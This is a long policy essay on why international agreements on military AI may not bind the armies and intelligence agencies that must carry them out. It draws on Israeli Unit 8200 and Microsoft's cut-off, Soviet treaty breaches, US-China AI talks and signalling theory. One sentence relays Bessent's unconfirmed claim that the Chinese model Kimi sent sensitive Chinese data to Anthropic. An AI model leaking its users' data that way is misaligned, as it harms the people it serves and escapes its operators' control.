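The known threats of punishment concern disclosure. Swan's *Naza controversy* (2026) reported that the IDF was considering legal action against the filmmakers. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *UK release of Naza* (2026), a report hostile to Netanyahu, he has argued that the soldiers in the film should be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. This evidence is only suggestive, because leaders who thought the film false might also want to punish its makers.

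Such threats make it less likely that leaders will hear of the next departure. Describing military technology without the government's approval is already a crime in Israel. According to Dwoskin, the reorganisation inside Unit 8200 removed several leaders whom others considered resistant to AI. Former commanders said it also weakened a tradition that let junior analysts take warnings directly to senior leaders.

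### Civilian rules on AI

In December 2023, ten weeks into the war, the innovation and justice ministries published Israel's first national policy on AI regulation and ethics. It lists human oversight, safety and accountability among the problems raised by private companies' use of AI, and leaves each sector's regulator to deal with them, preferably through voluntary standards. The policy does not cover military units that score people as suspected militants.

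The national AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office has a superior who can also give orders to the defence minister, but it has published no rule on targeting. The Defence Ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration is part of the ministry's research and development directorate, according to Zeteo's *Big Tech Is Powering Israel's AI War Machine*, which draws on a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. This suggests that the administration develops technology and does not supervise how units use it. The Intelligence Directorate sets the rules that bind analysts, and the army's own orders bind commanders.

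### Microsoft's decision

Microsoft enforced its terms of service against Israeli military intelligence in 2025. On 6 August The Guardian reported that the IDF was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. The company opened a review, and its president, Brad Smith, told employees the result on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). Microsoft had found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the Defence Ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company disabled certain cloud and AI services for a unit of the ministry, which The Guardian identified as Unit 8200.

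Microsoft's privacy commitments forbade it to look at the stored data, so the reviewers used the company's own accounts, emails and documents. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access. Microsoft therefore acted as a "fire alarm", in Feaver's term, only after journalists prompted it.

Microsoft's decision also did not change the targeting rules. The Associated Press had reported that the ministry used Azure to translate communications and to feed AI systems tied to airstrikes, according to SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*. In his announcement, Smith based the decision only on the ban on mass surveillance and did not mention airstrikes. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, and a second review by outsiders was still under way.

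Microsoft's action probably did Unit 8200 little harm. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the IDF nor Amazon answered the newspaper's questions.

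## Whether an international agreement binds the agencies that must carry it out

Israel's civilian AI policy never reached the officers who set the numbers in the military's targeting software. An international agreement starts even further from the people who must carry it out, because diplomats negotiate it abroad. It achieves little until officers, analysts or programmers at home change how they work.

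Suppose two states promise that a person will approve every strike that software recommends. The promise has to survive five steps.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Delegates find words that fit what the armies really do | Nobody at the table knows which systems the armies have |
| Signature | Leaders commit the whole state | The text exempts the armed forces |
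| Internal orders | Officials turn the text into instructions | Nobody writes the instruction, or the army writes a looser one |
| Practice | Units obey in wartime and in secret | The gain from departing exceeds the expected penalty |
| Inspection | The other side checks | A unit that obeys looks the same from outside as one that does not |

Someone in the army has to turn the treaty into instructions in a manual, a step that is easy to overlook. If the treaty requires an officer to approve each strike, that person may write instead that an officer "supervises" each one. Supervision does not require approval, so the manual would permit strikes that the diplomats thought they had banned. The state could then violate the treaty even if every soldier followed orders.

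### Bargaining abroad and at home

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, described diplomacy as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator bargains both with foreign counterparts and with the people at home whose consent the deal needs. Putnam called the deals that those people would accept the "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

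Domestic consent to an international agreement can take forms other than a vote in parliament. In Putnam's example, a debtor government accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund and then finds that its trade unions won't cooperate. Putnam also counted government agencies among the domestic groups whose consent matters, and an army can withhold cooperation less visibly than a union can.

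Suppose two countries negotiate limits on autonomous weapons, on a scale where 0 means no limits and 10 means a total ban. Their foreign ministries would each accept anything from 4 to 8, so they sign a treaty at 6. One country's army would accept only 0 to 3. If that army had taken part, the talks would have failed, because the other country would not go below 4. Leaving the army out made a treaty possible, but the treaty now depends on that army to carry out limits it never accepted.

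Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a deal it could have kept, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver because people at home will not go along. An agency's breach is voluntary defection if the leader tacitly approves it and involuntary if the agency is defying the leader. Drift falls in between, because a leader who never sent the order can hardly claim that the agency ignored it.

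A negotiator whose position at home is weak may win concessions by saying "my generals would never accept that," so negotiators have reason to exaggerate how constrained they are.

At the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold reports that other delegates privately suspected a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with other states and with domestic groups at the same time.

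Earlier that week a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The majority then retreated from a "protocol" to an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

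A UN arms conference decided that a group of government experts will work on an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

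The Russian delegation's claim that it lacked instructions is doubtful. The conference lasted five days and the main proposal was known early in the week, so Moscow had time to send them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Russian Defence Ministry objected or the Foreign Ministry did not want a treaty.

The consensus rule makes such domestic objections unusually powerful, because an army that persuades its government can block a text for everyone. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters midway through the conference, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms, so even without Russia the majority would have had to persuade or bypass Washington.

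### Five agencies and one promise

A state can keep most promises about AI only if several of its agencies comply. A promise not to use AI against another country's hospital networks, for example, would require restraint from the army, the signals intelligence agency, the foreign intelligence service, the security police and any ministry that hires private hackers.

If each of the five complies with probability 0.95, and each one's conduct is independent of the others', the chance that all five comply is

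0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

A foreign government would face nearly a one in four chance of at least one breach, even though each agency is very reliable. If four agencies each comply with probability 0.99 and a secret one complies with probability 0.6, the chance that all five comply is 0.99⁴ × 0.6 ≈ 0.58.

Making the four reliable agencies perfectly reliable would raise that figure only to 0.60, while improving the secret agency from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise it to 0.77. A government that wants others to trust its promises should therefore focus on making the agency that is hardest to watch more reliable.

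Agencies seldom comply independently of one another, because they share a leader. Suppose the leader cares about the agreement with probability 0.8, and each agency complies with probability 0.99 if the leader cares and 0.79 if not. Each agency's overall probability of complying is still 0.95, but the chance that all five comply rises from 0.77 under independence to 0.82, because the agencies now tend to lapse together. If they always complied or lapsed together, the chance would be 0.95.

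Dependence between agencies can also lower the chance that all of them comply. When an army stops a banned project, an intelligence service may take it over, so one agency's compliance leads to another's breach. If lapses never coincided, their chances would add up to 0.25, leaving a 0.75 chance that every agency complies.

For five equally reliable agencies, the probability that all of them comply is between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on how their conduct is linked. For the uneven group it is between 0.56 and 0.60 however their conduct is linked, and the upper limit is the secret agency's own probability of complying. Wrongly assuming that the agencies act independently matters much less than misjudging the reliability of the weakest one.

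The probabilities are invented, and the calculation counts any lapse as a failure, though a regulator's late report does far less harm than a hidden weapons programme. Weighting the breaches by harm would make the secret agency count for even more.

### Two Soviet agreements of 1972

In the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union signed two arms agreements within seven weeks. It violated one on a huge scale and largely complied with the other.

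The Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described the debate in Moscow over signing it in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985). The Foreign Ministry wanted to sign for propaganda reasons. The military had no intention of giving up the weapons, but it told the diplomats to go ahead, because without controls nobody would know. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved.

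The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and it came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme used Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines, as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

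Only a small circle of Soviet officials knew about the country's biological weapons programme. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the papers of a Central Committee official, describes a memo on the programme sent to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in May 1990. A scientist had defected to Britain the year before, and the British and American ambassadors had just protested. By then Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also knew about the programme, but most of the diplomats who had defended the Soviet record abroad probably did not.

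The Politburo had tacitly approved the breach from the start. The people who spoke to foreigners were among those who knew least about it, so even a sincere denial from a Soviet diplomat was worthless as evidence.

The other agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in Helsinki in November 1969 and dealt with long-range missiles and defences against them. General Nikolai Ogarkov was the senior military officer on the Soviet team. According to John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn* (1973), Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and said the Americans had no reason to disclose what they knew about Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, because such matters concerned only the military. The story comes from the American side, but it fits the way the talks worked, in which the Americans supplied the figures for Soviet forces as well as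 their own.

The Soviet diplomats' ignorance mattered little to the outcome, because American satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and both sides promised not to interfere with the counting. In the biological case, Washington had little to rely on except the diplomats' word. The missile limits also let the Soviet army keep most of what it was building, whereas the biological treaty would have ended a whole line of work.

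### American and Chinese talks without soldiers

An agreement on AI would resemble one on biological weapons more than one on missiles, because satellites cannot detect what software does. It therefore matters who takes part when the United States and China discuss AI.

| Talks | American side | Chinese side | Armed forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council, State Department, Commerce | Foreign Ministry, three other ministries and commissions, the internet regulator, the party's foreign affairs commission | None listed | No joint statement |
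| Lima, November 2024 | Biden | Xi | None named | Statement on nuclear decisions |
| New York, September 2026 | Treasury, trade representative | Vice Premier He Lifeng | None named | AI dialogue agreed that week |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump | Xi | None named | Spoken understanding on military AI |

Sheehan lists both delegations to the Geneva talks, taking the Chinese list from Beijing's own account, but is less sure that the American list is complete. Neither list names anyone who commands troops or runs an intelligence service, though American officers may have influenced the talks from home, since the National Security Council coordinates with the Pentagon. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led its side, although the ministry's arms control department handles AI.

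The channel ended after Trump succeeded Biden. Asia Society analysts say this was mainly because the generalist diplomats who staffed it had neither the technical knowledge nor the authority to keep it going. The change of president might explain it just as well, because Trump's officials had little reason to keep a channel that Biden's had built.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons went better, probably because it required so little. The White House announced it (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024), and the official Chinese summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

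According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Before an earlier summit, Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told Breaking Defense that any AI agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". He thought even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree on nuclear weapons.

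Two months before Lima, China had declined to sign a non-binding text from a summit on military AI in Seoul. According to Fortune (2024), that text called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The Lima wording covered only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". An AI system that warned a president of incoming missiles would arguably fall under the Seoul wording but not the Lima wording. The Seoul text contained much else that China may have disliked, so the nuclear sentence may not be why it declined to sign.

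In the departure condition, b is very small for the Lima promise, because no general gains by letting software launch a nuclear war and no leader wants to give up the power to decide. The promise will probably hold, but that shows little about how either government would keep a promise that required its army to give something up.

### The Treasury and the trade officials

When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, Beijing listed the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington published no matching statement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that the governments had announced few details two months later. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, argued for talking anyway because it would show Washington China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and mentioned exploiting them. Chinese security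 officials could see that as a good reason not to send their experts.

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, so trade negotiators ran it. On 20 September He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in its last line that they also discussed AI.

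Days later, at the White House summit, the leaders agreed on the dialogue and on a channel for AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both under the seventh of eight results. A separate promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication follows the list. AI and military crisis communication were thus handled separately, and no published text connects them.

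Having finance officials lead the talks has some advantages. Bessent and He know each other, have bargained for more than a year and can reach their leaders directly, which the Geneva delegates could not. However, neither can give orders to the military. Bessent can promise a tariff cut and arrange it with Greer, but Trump would have to order the Pentagon to carry out a promise about drones.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither goal had much to do with the Treasury's usual work. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety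 cooperation* (2026) described the two men as taking opposing positions.

The understanding on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent described it on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions from that interview. Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

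Suppose an officer orders an offensive in which 200 drones choose their own targets. The third version of the promise permits this because a person launched the operation, but the first forbids it because software decided whom to attack. The Pentagon and the PLA could each pick the version that suited them and say they were keeping the agreement.

No written statement from the talks contains any of the versions of the understanding (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. The understanding has therefore not clearly reached the second of the five steps. Leaders can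 still act on a spoken promise, and the best sign that they had done so would be a new clause in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 or a published PLA regulation.

Bessent was also asked about chip exports, on which he and the commerce secretary had disagreed, and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". The same commitment would be reassuring about military AI if Trump had given instructions on it, but none are known.

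### Laws and treaties that leave the armed forces out

Other governments have written binding rules on AI, but mostly for civilians. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. But if an army lends a face-recognition system to the police, the Act covers how the police use it.

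The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The United States and Israel were among the first to sign. The convention does not cover national defence. Its parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

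A state can comply fully with both texts while its army and intelligence services use AI as they like. These agencies are the most likely to break a commitment, but they have made none, so the weakest-link calculation does not include them.

The American government launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls on armed forces to review weapons for legality, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, but it is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. The first version, from February, also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other states joined in November left this out.

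The exclusions have a reasonable defence. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act could hardly have covered it. Many governments would have refused to sign a convention that covered their intelligence services. An explicit exclusion is also more honest than a broad promise that the army intends to ignore, because other states can see what is not covered. The exclusions do harm when ministers cite such a law abroad as proof that their country uses AI responsibly, without adding that it does not cover the armed forces.

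### Do firm leaders solve the problem?

Leaders with firm control of their armies have kept arms control treaties that their generals disliked, which is strong evidence that an international agreement can bind the agencies that must carry it out. The Soviet army wanted to keep the SS-23 missile and put its range below the limit in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but Gorbachev gave the missile up under the treaty. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles between them, with each other's inspectors watching.

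The biological programme shows that firm control also allows a breach, since the same kind of leadership could order one and keep it secret for almost two decades. Under a strong leader the agencies comply or breach together, so the five probabilities reduce to one, the chance that the leader intends to comply. That helps a foreign government only if it can judge the leader's intentions or check whether the agencies are complying.

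Verification worked even when a government broke a treaty deliberately. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. He said that the leadership had needed years to learn the whole truth. His claim fits Krasner's remark about leaders who prefer to look ineffectual, since a project of that size needed approval from the top.

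The objection therefore holds for promises about things that outsiders can count, but it is weaker for AI software. Xi can hardly check what the PLA does with its software, and the National Security Agency used Mythos despite a public ban. Both cases suggest that a leader's firm public position does not determine what the agencies will do, though neither shows bad faith towards another state.

### Remedies

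Bringing officers into the delegation makes its apparent win-set, the range of agreements that would be accepted at home, match the real one. The talks may then fail, but they would do so before anyone relies on the result. Ogarkov's example shows that an officer's presence is not enough, because a general in the delegation can still withhold information from his own diplomats. It would help more to include the officials who will later draft the internal order carrying out the agreement, and to have them read their draft to the other side.

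Some talks can proceed without the military. Sheehan's list of the best Chinese counterparts for each topic includes no military body, and he expects the main safety measures to be domestic, with the United States and China at most comparing notes on risks and testing. That seems right for civilian models. The National Security Agency is harder to leave out because it decides which American models count as dangerously capable of hacking, though the Asia Society's analysts doubt that it belongs in the first rounds. Commerce officials could promise to share test results that the agency would then refuse to release.

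Domestic law can make an international commitment binding on agencies that diplomats do not control. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires every member to criminalise the activities it bans and to name a national authority responsible for the treaty. In December 2024 Congress declared in the annual defence law that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This is only a statement of policy, but a later president would need Congress to repeal it. Domestic law constrains the army less in China and Russia, where it answers to a leader whom no court would overrule. Even in the United States, judges often defer to the Pentagon, and people cannot sue over programmes they do not know about.

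Talks between armed forces have worked better than their low profile suggests. In 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, the American and Soviet navies negotiated an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. Naval officers met every year to review it, and it outlasted several crises between their governments. The navies that negotiated the agreement also had to carry it out, and neither wanted collisions.

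The crisis memorandum that the American and Chinese militaries have promised would be a natural place for rules on uncrewed ships and aircraft that meet at close range, but leaders suspend military contacts to send political signals. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military channels after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and high-level contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

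Inspection is the hardest remedy to apply to AI, because inspectors can count missiles but can never be sure of finding every copy of a targeting program. They could instead check the program's log of recommendations and approvals. A state could give the other side a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered an entry. After a disputed strike, the state would show the relevant entries and the other side would check them against the code. This would expose later tampering, but not an entry that was false from the start or a second system that kept no log. Armies would also worry about revealing how they fight.

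Narrow promises are easier to check. The Lima promise concerns a small number of crews and command posts, whereas nobody could inspect "any military decisions". An observer at a launch drill could count the people who have to act before a missile can fly, but could not tell whether their instructions came from software.

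## How other states read conflicting messages about AI risk

Governments can rarely inspect another state's software, so they judge its intentions from what its officials say and what its armed forces do. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise or threat is easy to make, so it persuades an adversary only if the speaker would regret going back on it.

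In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its commitments credible. It can sink a cost by giving something up now, such as a drone programme it has already built. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, as a president does by making a televised pledge that voters will remember. Both produce a costly signal, which is something a state would be unlikely to say or do unless it meant it.

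Both men mostly treated the sender as a single actor. In a real state, the foreign ministry may make the promise while the army would bear the burden of keeping it, so the diplomats give up very little by making it.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose a government gives even odds, 0.5, that its neighbour intends to restrain its military use of AI. The neighbour's foreign ministry then promises restraint. A sincere state would make that promise with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.7, since promising is free and looks good. The government's belief in the neighbour's restraint becomes

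(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

The same sum works for any signal, and only the two likelihoods change.

| Signal | Likelihood if the state intends restraint | Likelihood if it does not | Belief in restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry's promise | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Costly change by the armed forces | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| The same change in a divided state | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
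| Alarming weapons test | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| The same test in a divided state | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

An army could, with foreign officers watching, remove the software that lets its drones choose targets. Many sincere states would find that too great a sacrifice, but hardly any insincere state would do it, so it is far more persuasive than a promise.

A state might see its neighbour test a drone swarm that attacks without a person's approval. If the neighbour's agencies are well coordinated, the test is almost conclusive evidence that its government is not restrained. If they often surprise one another, the test is weaker evidence, because it could happen under a restrained government that did not intend it.

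A divided state therefore gets the benefit of the doubt after a bad act, but its warnings and reassurances are less convincing. If its leaders ordered the test as a warning, the neighbour may dismiss it as a blunder. Generals may block a change that requires sacrifice even when the leaders are sincere, and they may retire a system to save money rather than to show restraint. The change then raises the neighbour's belief that the leaders are sincere only to 0.60.

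States often promise restraint and carry out tests in the same month. After seeing both, an observer would put the probability that leaders intend restraint at about 0.04 for a well-coordinated state and 0.30 for a divided one. If leaders who intend restraint can impose it 70 per cent of the time, the chance of actual restraint in the divided state is about 0.21.

Schelling pointed out that a state can sometimes gain from seeming not to be fully in control. A threat that no sensible leader would carry out becomes believable if the threatened outcome could happen without the leader choosing it. Division within a government can therefore strengthen threats of escalation, even though it weakens warnings that depend on the leader's considered judgement.

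### Three Chinese surprises

The result depends heavily on how often a restrained government would be surprised by its own army. Foreign analysts base their guesses for China largely on three incidents.

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite about 860 kilometres above the Earth, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The Foreign Ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January. Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, wondered publicly how far up the Chinese government knowledge and approval of the test had gone. Gill and Kleiber (2007), in *China's Space Odyssey*, argued that the army had probably not informed important civilian offices, including the Foreign Ministry.

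On 11 January 2011 China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight, hours before the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, met President Hu Jintao in Beijing. Gates asked about the flight, and Hu told him it was a scheduled test unrelated to the visit. Gates said afterwards that the civilian leaders had seemed surprised. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), he describes Hu turning to his officers to ask whether the report was true.

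In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China's Foreign Ministry expressed regret and called it a civilian weather airship blown off course by wind. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. That June, Biden said Xi had been embarrassed because he had not known where the balloon was.

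Sceptics have a good case that leaders knew more than this. Hu chaired the Central Military Commission, which controls the weapons programmes. For *Understanding China's Antisatellite Test*, Kulacki and Lewis (2008) interviewed Chinese people familiar with the satellite programme and traced it back to the 1980s. They concluded that its leaders had failed to foresee the foreign reaction, which is different from not knowing about the test. Photographs of the J-20 on a runway had been on Chinese websites for weeks, and censors could have removed them. American officials said that China had flown balloons over more than 40 countries, so the programme was hardly a secret from the leadership.

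The witnesses also had motives. Biden was trying to restore relations with Xi, and it was easier to forgive Xi if he had not known. Hu benefited from looking surprised because he was due in Washington a week later. In *China's Assertive Behavior*, Swaine (2012) found little hard evidence that the army had acted against its civilian leaders, and thought poor coordination of tests and operations was more plausible.

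Much of this disagreement disappears if approving a programme is separated from knowing its dates. Leaders very probably approved all three programmes, but they may well not have known what would happen on a particular day. In that case, they did not choose the timing.

The Chinese leaders' later conduct fits this reading but does not prove it. China has not destroyed another satellite in orbit, and in September 2023 American officials told CNN that the balloon programme seemed to have stopped, but leaders who had ordered both acts and regretted the consequences would also have stopped. An observer who takes a middle view, giving a restrained Chinese government a 0.1 chance of presiding over an alarming test, would end up with a 0.14 probability that the government is restrained.

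### What American officials say about dangerous models

Statements about AI risk are also hard for other states to interpret because agencies use the word "risk" for different things. On 30 June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (AFP, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, 2026). He also wanted the CIA to have them quickly, saying it could not wait for a risk-free approach and had "to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

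In a Chinese-language headline about Ratcliffe's comparison, the Russian state outlet Sputnik said that the White House regards AI as a digital nuclear weapon, presenting one agency head's remark as national policy. Ratcliffe had said only that he and other presidential advisers were discussing the models' effects, and that the comparison would hold if people misused the models.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued their own warning on 22 June. They said assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, noted that the agencies also encouraged companies to use AI. The article,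 published in an American magazine, wrongly attributes that month's export controls on an Anthropic model to the State Department instead of the Commerce Department. A foreign embassy could make the same mistake.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

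Bessent, who leads the talks with Beijing, has himself given several different messages. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). By October he was proposing to cooperate with China on incidents. Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

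The Commerce Department has communicated mostly through its actions. Its June ban on foreigners using Fable 5 was the most costly American act of the year on AI risk, because it hurt an American company. But it was a poor signal, since a government might impose such a ban either because it feared the model or merely to keep a commercial lead. The ban ended two weeks later without explanation, so the motive remained unclear.

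### What Chinese officials say

Chinese agencies also mean different things by AI risk. Bodies under the internet regulator listed loss of human control as a danger in Framework 2.0. According to Brown, China's spy chief warned in September 2026 that AI could fuel information and "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten ideological stability. On his visit to Washington that month, Xi said AI must develop under human control.

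An American official who reads only statements by China's spy chief will probably conclude that Beijing's talk of AI safety is about censorship, but the framework from China's regulator lists dangers much like those that Western laboratories publish.

Documents written for Chinese officials are better evidence of China's views on AI risk than speeches to foreigners. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi has recently singled out "technological loss of control". The emergency plan gives local officials work to do, and its drafters had little reason to invent a danger to impress Washington.

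Bessent gave Axios a different account of what changed minds in Beijing. He said Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open models were until Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed this account, which favours the American position.

| Speaker | Message | Interest that may shape it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA director | Misused models could resemble nuclear weapons, and the CIA needs AI fast | Money and freedom to adopt AI |
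| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Hacking risks are growing within months | A larger role in protecting networks |
| Trump | Fears are exaggerated and delay would help China | Economic growth and a lead over China |
| Commerce Department | Barred foreigners from a model, then lifted the ban | Both export sales and export controls |
| Chinese internet regulator's bodies | Loss of control is among the main dangers | Authority over AI companies |
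| China's spy chief | AI can carry hostile ideas | Political security |
| Xi | AI must stay under human control | Looking responsible abroad |

Each message fits its speaker's job, which limits what a listener can learn from it. Randall Calvert, a political scientist, showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that advice can be most informative when it runs against the adviser's known leaning. Listeners learn little from a cybersecurity agency's warning about hackers, because the agency would probably give that warning in any year. By this standard, Bessent's remark that companies should slow down deserves more weight than Ratcliffe's simile, because the remark conflicts with the president's line and with Bessent's own comments on the race.

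### A test result that nobody else can check

Governments could overcome these biases by publishing tests that foreign laboratories can repeat, because a false alarm would then embarrass the agency that raised it. Suppose CAISI would announce a danger with 90% probability if it were real and, knowing that others could check, with 5% probability if it were not. Its announcement would then raise a foreign reader's confidence that the danger was real from 50% to about 95%.

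If the test is secret, officials can raise a false alarm with less fear of exposure. If they would announce a nonexistent danger with probability 0.5, an announcement raises another state's belief that the danger is real only to 0.64. An announcement that a model is safe is also weak evidence when the test is secret.

When CAISI paused its published evaluations in June, Chinese officials may reasonably have wondered whether the Americans had found something alarming or simply moved the work to another agency. Nothing published since then would let them tell which.

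Secrecy also limits what American negotiators can offer. Bessent expects to trade testing methods with Beijing, but the NSA may refuse to share the most useful ones. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. CAISI's unclassified work on chemistry and biology would suit that approach, as would, probably, results on older models after developers have fixed the faults.

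### The channel for AI incidents

A direct communication channel between the U.S. and Chinese governments could prevent some misreadings. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covered the channel in one sentence.

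#### Who answers

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that follow-up to the first AI dialogue would continue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). If nothing changes, the Treasury and Vice Premier He's staff would be the natural choices for the channel, but neither group tests models or monitors networks for attacks.

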